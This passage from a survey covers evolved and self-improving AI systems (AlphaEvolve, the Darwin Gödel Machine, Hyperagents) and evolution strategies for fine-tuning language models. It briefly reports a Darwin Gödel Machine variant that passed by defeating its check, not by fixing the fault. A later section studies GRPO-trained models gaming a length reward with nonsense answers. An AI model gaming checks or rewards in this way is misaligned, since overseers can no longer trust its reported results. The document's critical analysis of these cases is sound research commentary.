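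One of these was the cap set problem. The task is to choose as many lists of n digits as possible, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so that no three of the lists add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. For n = 2 the maximum is four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6.

FunSearch evolves a short function that gives every list a priority. A fixed program, written by people, then builds the set by repeatedly adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't break the rule. The score is the size of the finished set. The search repeats these steps:

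1. Choose one of several separate populations, called islands, and draw two functions from it, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. Put both in a prompt, the worse one first, and have the language model write the next version.
3. Run the new function. Discard it if it fails or takes too long, and otherwise store it with its score.
4. From time to time, empty the worse half of the islands and restart each one with a copy of a good function from a surviving island.

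After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before. Because the result was a readable function, Romera-Paredes and colleagues could study how it worked. On a related problem, they noticed that the evolved function treated some positions symmetrically and used that symmetry to improve on the first search's result.

The fixed program also prevents false records. It builds only sets that obey the rule, whatever priority function the language model writes, so a bad function produces a small set.

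### AlphaEvolve

In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which can evolve longer programs in any programming language. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from a database into prompts and has language models propose changes. The evaluator runs and ranks the resulting programs, and the best correct ones are added to the database. Islands or a MAP-Elites grid keep the programs in the database varied, for instance in length.

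The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications. Google DeepMind reports that an evolved scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

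In the result closest to self-improvement, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. This made the operation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The 1% reduction is more relevant than the 23% speedup to whether AI speeds up its own development.

People still do much of the work of deciding what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months refining goals and scores to guide AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. They had to discover constraints they had not thought to state at the start.

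The method does not seem to depend on Google's own models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, while the program that runs the search stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Because such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

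Their system evolves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model instructions and tools. The language model stays fixed, so the genome is the surrounding program. The first agent had only two tools. One ran commands, and the other viewed or overwrote whole files. The search then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive that at first contains only this agent.
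2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent's code.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to 50 more, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench go on to a total of 200.
5. Every new agent that still works and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

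Each run made 80 new agents. The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that solves a share α of the tasks and has n working offspring gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The agents below are invented.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working offspring | Weight | Chance of selection |
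|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 4 | 0.009 | 2% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 67% |
| C | 50% | 3 | 0.125 | 31% |

Agent B is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, even though agent C solves more tasks. The first agent still has a small chance of being chosen, so the search can return to it.

### Which parts produced the gains

Zhang and colleagues used the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. The table shows the best score each version reached on the tasks used in the search.

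| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, an agent damaged by a bad edit had to write the next edit. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

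The third row matters most for self-improvement, because the agent that writes the edits stays fixed. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full method. Self-modification helped, but more than half of the gain on each benchmark did not depend on it. The comparison also favours the full method, which cost about $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the fixed-editor version.

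More direct evidence that the agents became better editors comes from SWE-bench, where 51.3% of new agents could still edit code under the full method, compared with 32.5% when the first agent wrote every edit.

A software engineer might have suggested many of the edits. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text without rewriting the rest. One edit made the agent try again, up to three attempts in total, if its answer was empty or changed only the test files. Others made it attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. Better agents tended to cost more to run, so some of the gain may come from more computation per task.

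The best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source system, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The best Polyglot agent far outperformed Aider, a popular human-designed agent, but it scored its 38.0% on 50 tasks that had guided the search. On the full benchmark, it scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other language models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot, which had used o3-mini to solve the tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 35.6% to 36.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot agent's changes look more like remedies for o3-mini's particular weaknesses.

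SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). The 50% score is therefore an unreliable measure of the agent's ability. The comparison between versions is less affected, because they used the same language model and the same tasks.

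### What stayed fixed, and a defeated check

The agents could not change the language model's weights, the rule for choosing parents, the archive, the benchmark or the instructions for the model that proposed improvements.

That model also saw the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could have leaked into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the records and the edits and found no sign of this. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. Memorized SWE-bench answers would not explain that gain. But in a separate experiment, one variant met its target by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault.

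### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on testing its agents on the same skill they use to improve themselves, which is programming. A better score therefore suggests that an agent is also better at editing its own code. An agent that evolved to write better poems would not necessarily get better at this.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and several universities, therefore made the improvement procedure editable as well. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the task and a meta agent that rewrites the program. The meta agent can rewrite itself, including how it decides what to change. In the main experiments, the language model, the method for choosing parents and the scoring stayed fixed.

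They tested this on coding, paper review and robot reward design. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The figures are medians of five runs on the test tasks, except that the coding test covers all of Polyglot, including the tasks used in the search. The last column shows the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had adapted by hand for paper review and robot reward design.

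| Task | First hyperagent | Best evolved hyperagent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307 |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.590 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

The gain in paper review is much smaller than it looks. Zhang and colleagues point out that the first hyperagent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Figures in one hyperagent's notes imply that about half the papers had been accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. An existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630.

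The same problem affects the ablation. When the meta agent could not change, the median score in paper review was still 0.0 after 100 rounds. An agent that answers yes-or-no questions in a usable format would almost never get them all wrong, so most of these runs probably never fixed the format. The result shows that an editable meta agent was better at fixing the format, but it is weak evidence of how much better that agent was at improving the reviews themselves.

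Robot reward design is a better test because the first agent sometimes produced a working reward. The evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often got no further than rewards that made it stand tall. The difference in scores was not statistically significant for either task outside coding. Hyperagents did about as well as a procedure that people had adapted to each task, without needing that adaptation.

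Some changes to the meta agent were useful for any task. One hyperagent added code to record scores and compare recent rounds with earlier ones. Another addition was a memory of what had worked. In one entry, the hyperagent recorded that its last change had made it accept 94% of papers and planned a correction.

### Do the improvements speed each other up?

In an accelerating loop, each improvement makes the next one come sooner or go further. A system can improve for a long time without accelerating in this way. Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of acceleration in the hyperagents paper. They moved evolved hyperagents to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, froze each meta agent, and measured how far it could improve a task agent in 50 rounds.

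| What they transferred | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The meta agents had evidently learned something about making improvements that also applied to other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, the gain was 0.0. The starting agents again failed because of their answer format, so part of the 0.620 comes from the ability to notice and fix that problem.

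The advantage did not last. When the meta agents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not significant, whereas an accelerating loop should have widened the gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that gains get harder as scores rise, so a small lead at high scores may still mean something. That is possible, but a task with so little room for further improvement cannot show whether the loop was accelerating. They acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

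The fixed language model may also limit how much such loops can improve an agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists "Agent Framework Saturation" as a critical negative result for SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code. The term suggests that changes to the program around a model eventually stop helping much. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent made small gains on Polyglot when it used stronger models, which fits this explanation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggested letting an agent rewrite the code that trains its language model, but left this to future work because of the cost.

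Better selection of parents might help too, because an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This improves the choice of parents, but it doesn't by itself make successive improvements larger.

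In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from late September that has not been peer-reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the wider field. Existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no study has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. They identify feedback quality and the need for independent validation as central constraints.

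## Evolution strategies for training language models (2023–2026)

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite the program around a language model without changing the model's weights. An evolution strategy can change the weights, but by 2018 estimates, a model with a billion weights would have needed millions of copies per update.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), by Sadhika Malladi and colleagues, introduced MeZO, a method for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further for a particular purpose. For each update, MeZO picks one random direction in the space of all the weights, scores the model a small step forward and a small step back along it, and moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the difference between the scores. Its population is a single mirrored pair of the kind used in OpenAI's evolution strategy.

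MeZO was attractive because it needs less memory than backpropagation. It only has to run the model, while backpropagation also has to store gradients and intermediate results. Most of the tests were on supervised fine-tuning, where each example comes with the right answer, and there MeZO did about as well as ordinary training. It was still unclear whether such a method could teach a model to reason when the only feedback was a right-or-wrong score.

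### Thirty copies of a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained every weight of models with up to 14 billion weights in this way, using a population of 30. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program draws 30 random seeds, one per copy.
2. For each seed, it generates random noise for the model's first layer, multiplies the noise by σ = 0.001 and adds it to that layer's weights. It then does the same for the next layer, until it has changed the whole model.
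3. The changed model answers a set of training problems, always choosing the most probable next token. The score is based on its answers.
4. The program regenerates the same noise from the seed and subtracts it, which restores the original model.
5. After scoring all the copies, it standardises each score R as Z = (R − mean)/(standard deviation).
6. It adds (α/N) · Z · ε to the weights for every copy, where ε is that copy's noise and α = 0.0005 is the step size.

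The program again stores random seeds instead of the noise itself, which would take up about 456 gigabytes for 30 copies of a model with 7.6 billion weights, at two bytes per weight. It holds the noise for only one layer at a time.

In the third step, each copy of the model answers deterministically, which removes one source of randomness from its score. GRPO requires the model to choose its words partly at random because it learns by comparing different answers from the same model. The evolution strategy doesn't need this randomness because it compares copies with different weights, so their scores differ only because of their weights.

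Standardising also makes the update about equally long whether the copies differ a great deal or hardly at all, so the scores determine only its direction. If three copies solve 40%, 50% and 60% of the problems, their standardised scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Copies that solve 49.9%, 50.0% and 50.1% get the same scores.

Qiu and colleagues left out ranking, mirrored sampling and the other refinements in OpenAI's version to show what the basic method could do by itself.

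### A dispute about accuracy

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 49, 41 and 73, it can make 17 with 49 + 41 − 73. The evolution strategy beat every reinforcement learning baseline on all seven models tested, often by a wide margin.

Two other groups soon repeated the comparison on more tasks. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' code and found GRPO ahead on seven of eight combinations of model and task. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found the evolution strategy ahead on all four tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent, with GRPO as the baseline in the second and third studies.

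| Study | Model | Task | Evolution strategy | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 37.3 | 31.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 60.5 | 43.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 66.8 | 57.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 16.8 | 14.9 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 |
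| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Competition mathematics | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | School mathematics | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Countdown | 78.6 | 74.5 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Competition mathematics | 74.0 | 68.8 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Chemistry | 76.5 | 74.9 |
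| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Yes-no reading questions | 88.1 | 86.6 |

The first two studies both trained Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown. Their evolution strategy results are close, at 16.8% and 15.2%, but their GRPO baselines are 14.9% and 37.6%, although both used the same GRPO library, VERL. On this model, then, the disagreement is about how well GRPO works.

The most likely reason is tuning. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings per model for their older reinforcement learning programs, but ran VERL with its default settings. VERL produced the strongest baseline for six of their seven models. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one Hoy and colleagues chose for GRPO after trying four rates, though they used a different model.

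The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B are harder to explain, because both methods scored far higher in Abdi and colleagues' experiments than in Qiu and colleagues'. Different scoring may account for part of the gap. Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy a model reached at any point in training, while Qiu and colleagues report accuracy on separate test problems after 500 rounds.

Hoy and colleagues' figures for the evolution strategy in the table come from runs of 300 rounds, which they estimate took about 11 times as much computation as GRPO. After 100 rounds, with 3.7 times GRPO's computation, the evolution strategy was still slightly ahead on three tasks but trailed by 6.8 points on chemistry. Qiu and colleagues had instead given both methods the same number of answers to learn from, which gives GRPO more computation because each of its answers also needs a backward pass.

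Most of Hoy and colleagues' margins are also small compared with the noise. In a related set of runs, the untrained model averaged 61.4% on mathematics before training with the evolution strategy and 66.2% before training with GRPO, though the two scores should match because neither method had yet been applied. That 4.8-point gap is nearly as large as the biggest lead in their part of the table.

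On this evidence, neither method is reliably more accurate on short problems with checkable answers. The Llama-3.2-1B result suggests that the evolution strategy can do much worse than well-tuned GRPO on a particular model and task. The gap may be specific to that model, since Hoy and colleagues found that the two methods scored almost the same on Countdown with the larger Llama-3.2-3B (37.4% and 37.8%).

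Qiu and colleagues also report large gains on puzzles that the original models could hardly solve. A 3-billion-weight model went from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, and a 14-billion-weight model went from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles. These results show that the method works on larger models, but not how it compares with reinforcement learning, which they did not run on either.

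### One attempt or many

All these figures measure how often a model is right on its first attempt. Two papers from August 2026 argue that the evolution strategy's advantage is instead in how many problems a model can solve when allowed several attempts. Ba and colleagues argue that it has this advantage over GRPO in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, and Hayes and colleagues, who include several of the original Qiu group, argue similarly in *Beyond the Best Guess*.

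Two models with the same average accuracy on a single attempt can differ in how many problems they solve when given several attempts. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another has a 50% chance of solving either problem on each attempt. Both average 50% on a single attempt. With four attempts per problem, the first model still solves half of the problems, while the second has a 94% chance of solving each one.

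An evolution strategy can also directly train a model to get at least one of k answers right. Sarkar and colleagues used the probability of this as the score, which they describe as difficult for GRPO. A black-box method can be used with this score as easily as with any other.

### EGGROLL: cheap perturbations for large populations

Qiu and colleagues used their processors efficiently by having a few copies of the model answer many problems each. Testing many different copies at once is much slower, because a graphics processor is efficient when it loads a matrix of weights once and applies it to many inputs. If the noise added to each copy is independent, the processor has to load a different matrix for each one and uses each number in it only once.

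EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues published in November 2025, restricts the noise so that the copies can share most of the work. For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, it draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and r columns and B with n rows and r columns. The perturbation is

E = (1/√r) ABᵀ

When r = 1, A and B are lists of numbers, and the entry in row i and column j of E is the i-th number in A times the j-th number in B. Perturbing a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix this way takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million.

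For an input u, the layer's output is then

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The first term uses only M, so the processor can compute it for the whole population in one ordinary multiplication. The second term differs for each copy but takes little computation. With r = 1, the program combines u and B into a single number and multiplies the list A by it. Sarkar and colleagues reached 91% of the speed of running the unmodified model, and about a hundred times the speed of a plain evolution strategy with a large population.

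Every row of a rank-1 perturbation is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so each copy can test only a very simple change. Averaging the perturbations of several copies can produce a more complex change. For example, suppose A and B are both (1, 1) for one copy and both (1, −1) for another. The first perturbation is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, and the second has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Their average has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its rows are not multiples of each other.

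The weighted sum of N rank-r perturbations can have a rank of up to N times r. With rank-1 perturbations, a matrix 4,096 wide therefore needs at least 4,096 perturbed copies before its update can have full rank. Sarkar and colleagues used large enough populations in all their main experiments. LoRA, a common way to save memory in gradient training, also uses two thin matrices, but it keeps the whole change to the model low-rank.

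The restriction seems to do little harm. Sarkar and colleagues proved that even with r = 1, EGGROLL's update approaches the full method's as networks grow, provided σ is small enough. Across 16 games and control tasks, EGGROLL did better than OpenAI's evolution strategy on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two.

On the Countdown task, EGGROLL trained RWKV-7, a recurrent language model, with 1.5 billion weights to a score of 35%, while GRPO reached 23% with the same processor and time. The choice of model helped EGGROLL because a recurrent model needs the same amount of memory however long its text gets. EGGROLL could therefore generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate 64. On Qwen models, which are transformers, the two methods performed similarly.

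### A language model trained without gradients

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, a much harder test than fine-tuning an existing one. Backpropagation is awkward for this model because all its weights are 8-bit integers and it has no activation functions, so its only nonlinearity comes from clipping results that fall outside the 8-bit range.

The population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, while the amount of text per update stayed fixed. The largest population reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes would score 8.

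EGGROLL had two advantages in this comparison. Its run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers normally use stronger optimisers such as Adam for language models. The two models also had different designs, so the gap can't be attributed to the training method alone. Both were tiny, with six layers of width 256, and predicted text one character at a time.

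The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can stably train a language model that was not designed for gradient-based training. It also shows that when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, a larger population can help the model learn more from the same text. With a population of two, as in MeZO, the model did far worse on the same data.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Fine-tuning a model thousands of times larger evidently needs far fewer copies. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues explain this in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) by splitting each update into a useful part and a useless one. Let d be the number of weights and ĝ a vector of length 1 in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

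1. Each copy's noise is ε = uĝ + ε⊥. Here u is a single standard normal number, and ε⊥ is noise in the other d − 1 directions.
2. Suppose that near the current weights the score rises evenly along ĝ with slope s, and that nothing else affects it. A copy then scores sσu more than its parent. Standardising removes the slope and σ, which leaves Z = u.
3. Along ĝ, the update is α times the average of Z · u, or u². The expected value of u² is 1, so the expected useful movement, the signal, is α for any population size.
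4. Sideways, the update is α/N times the sum of N vectors u · ε⊥. Each is typically about √(d − 1) long. Because they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum is only √N times as long as one of them.

The sideways movement is therefore

α√((d − 1)/N)

For d = 7.6 billion and N = 30, the square root is about 16,000, so the model moves about 16,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit it moves in the useful one. This is a best case, because any noise in the scores weakens the signal further. Hoy and colleagues independently derived the same average and spread.

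Such an update is an extremely poor estimate of the gradient. Its correlation with the true gradient is about 0.006%, compared with 3.9% for the digit network of 2017. More copies would improve the estimate by shrinking the component perpendicular to the gradient, without increasing the component along it. This is worth doing only if the perpendicular movement does harm.

Sideways movement does harm if the score curves downward in those directions. Let Q be the matrix describing this curvature. Its trace, tr(Q), sums the curvature over all d directions, and the expected loss from sideways movement is about (α²/2N) tr(Q). Suppose, for illustration, that the signal raises accuracy by 1 point per update and that the loss with N copies is 6/N points. The model then gains nothing with 6 copies, 0.8 points with 30 and 0.98 points with 300. Going from 30 to 300 copies takes ten times as much compute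 but increases the gain by less than a quarter.

Dailey and colleagues found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model learning Sudoku. At several stages of training, they computed 30 separate updates for each population size. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at a population of about 30, while the updates kept getting shorter.

A population of 30 is enough only if tr(Q) is small, which requires the score to be almost flat in most directions. Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the curvature that matters in fine-tuning is indeed confined to relatively few dimensions. Another billion weights in flat directions would lengthen the sideways movement without adding to the loss. Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that the difficulty of optimization depends on how many directions affect the score, and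 these results support that claim for pretrained models. They don't show that such a small population would be enough for a large model with random starting weights.

### Better models from worse copies

The same analysis explains how a parent can keep improving even when almost none of its copies beat it. Dailey and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sudoku and Countdown for 500 rounds, scoring every copy on the same 800 problems, and recorded how many of the 30 copies beat their parent. A good share did at first, but partway through training the number fell to zero and stayed at or near it, while the parent kept improving. The same happened with another 7-billion-weight model and with a digit network of 60,000 weights.

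The copies do badly because they are far from their parent. With σ = 0.001, each copy of a 7.6-billion-weight model lies about 87 units away (σ√d). The update moves the parent only about 8 units, because most of the noise cancels in the average. Loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so by the formula above, it is about 120 times smaller for the update than for a typical copy.

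A copy that performs worse than its parent can still help identify which directions are better. Because the model has so many weights, all the perturbations have almost the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount. If a parent solves 70% of the problems and three copies solve 61%, 60% and 59%, standardising the scores removes the shared loss but still ranks the first direction above the third. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 directions at several distances from the parent. Directions that did relatively well far from the parent also tended to do relatively well close to it, where some copies beat the parent.

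Keeping the copies closer to the parent would avoid the paradox, but it made training slower. Very small changes to a model's weights make its accuracy jump slightly up or down, probably because individual answers flip between right and wrong. These jumps hide the differences between good and bad directions when the copies are too close to the parent, and curvature hides them when the copies are too far away, so the best σ lies in between. Rechenberg's one-in-five rule would have wrongly kept shrinking σ in these runs, because the success rate was zero.

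Averaging also matters. When Dailey and colleagues used only the best copy's direction each round, shortened to the length of a normal update, the model still improved, but considerably less. The other 29 copies add information about the useful direction and help cancel noise in other directions, an effect Beyer called genetic repair.

Dailey and colleagues, six of whom also worked on the original Qiu paper, call this a new paradigm that differs from gradient descent. That seems too strong. In their analysis, the average update points along the gradient, and Zhang, Clune and Stanley had already shown in 2017 that a far smaller network could learn from a very noisy estimate of the gradient. It is more surprising that a large language model can tolerate so much random movement in its weights. The experiments measured this tolerance on the task being trained, however, and changes to the weights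 that have little effect on Sudoku may still affect other tasks.

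## What evolution strategies change besides the trained task (2025–2026)

If an evolution strategy scores a model only on Sudoku, the search doesn't favour copies that keep their other abilities. It also can't distinguish a model that does what its designer wanted from one that scores just as well by cheating. Qiu and colleagues looked for cheating by using a reward that is easy to earn that way.

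### Rewarding short answers

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights, to answer questions briefly. An answer earned a higher reward the closer its length in characters was to that of the shortest correct answer. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was right. For example, the shortest correct answer to 3 + 5 is "8", so any single character would earn the full reward.

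Training used only two questions, this sum and a puzzle about whether penguins can fly. After 1,000 rounds, Qiu and colleagues tested the models on eight other simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. They ran each setting four times. In some GRPO runs, the model found the cheat and replied with short strings of nonsense symbols, but this did not happen in any run of the evolution strategy.

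GRPO's usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Qiu and colleagues estimated it for each token as r − log r − 1, where r is the original model's probability for that token divided by the trained model's. If the two models agree, the estimate is 0. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.8, the estimate is 0.19 when the original model gave it 0.4, and 3.39 when the original gave it 0.01. A setting called β sets the weight of this penalty in GRPO. The evolution strategy had no such penalty.

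In the table, a reward of 1 is the best possible, and the ± figures are standard deviations between runs.

| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Did any run cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 ± 0.61 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 ± 0.87 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 ± 0.81 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.38 ± 1.19 | no |
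| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 ± 0.10 | no |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 ± 0.21 | no |

The evolution strategy matched GRPO's rewards with less divergence and much less variation between runs. A strong enough penalty also stopped GRPO from cheating, but the right strength probably depends on the task. Lowering the learning rate instead did not work, because GRPO's answers stayed about as long as before at the two lowest rates.

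The averages in the first two rows leave out the runs that cheated. This probably makes GRPO look better than it is, but Qiu and colleagues don't say how many runs they left out, so cheating may have been rare or common. Eight clean runs are also limited evidence that the evolution strategy doesn't cheat. If each run had a one-in-four chance of cheating, all eight would still be clean about one time in ten.

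### Two explanations

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that an evolution strategy optimizes a neighbourhood of models. A cheat that works only for one exact set of weights would fail in most of the perturbed copies, so the search would move away from it. They cite the 2018 finding that networks trained this way tolerate changes to their weights, but that experiment used simulated walkers and did not test for cheating.

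The explanation also depends on the cheat being fragile. A model that answers every question with "#" might well keep doing so after small changes to its weights, and then averaging over nearby weights would favour the cheat. Qiu and colleagues could check this by perturbing the GRPO models that cheated and seeing whether they still produce nonsense.

Their other explanation seems more likely in this case. GRPO chooses tokens partly at random, so it occasionally tries a nonsense symbol, earns a high reward and makes that symbol more probable. The evolution strategy's copies always choose the most probable token, so the search could reward a nonsense symbol only if a perturbation made it the most probable token. This difference would give little protection against a cheat the model is already likely to use.

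Qiu and colleagues make much broader claims in their impact statement, where they describe evolution strategies as inherently less susceptible to reward hacking and conclude that models trained this way are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. They didn't test any guardrails, and one task with two training questions can't support such a general claim. None of the later studies below repeats the conciseness test.

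### Losing older abilities

Abdi and colleagues tested whether training harmed a model's existing abilities. While training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, they repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short description. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value, whereas HellaSwag accuracy stayed level with GRPO.

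After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. It changed weights throughout the model, whereas GRPO left about 95% of the weights within a millionth of their original values.

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in a row, running the evolution strategy for 100 rounds on each. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so it can't account for any difference between the methods. After each task they measured general knowledge with MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions) and the ability to follow precise instructions with IFEval (541 prompts). The table shows accuracy in percent.

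| After training on | MMLU, evolution strategy | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, evolution strategy | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Yes-no reading questions | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

The evolution strategy's loss of 3.7 points on MMLU is about 520 questions, too many for the choice of questions to explain. The IFEval changes are much weaker evidence, since a gain of 2.2 points is 12 prompts and a loss of 1.3 points is 7. Hoy and colleagues don't report how much scores on either benchmark varied between training runs.

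Training on later tasks with the evolution strategy also reduced the model's accuracy on Countdown. Over three runs, average Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% after Countdown training to 64.9% after the fourth task, while with GRPO it rose slightly, from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% with the evolution strategy and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

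Some side effects were useful. The evolution strategy raised Qwen's chemistry accuracy from about 64% to 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry, whereas GRPO produced no such gain.

### Movement on untrained tasks

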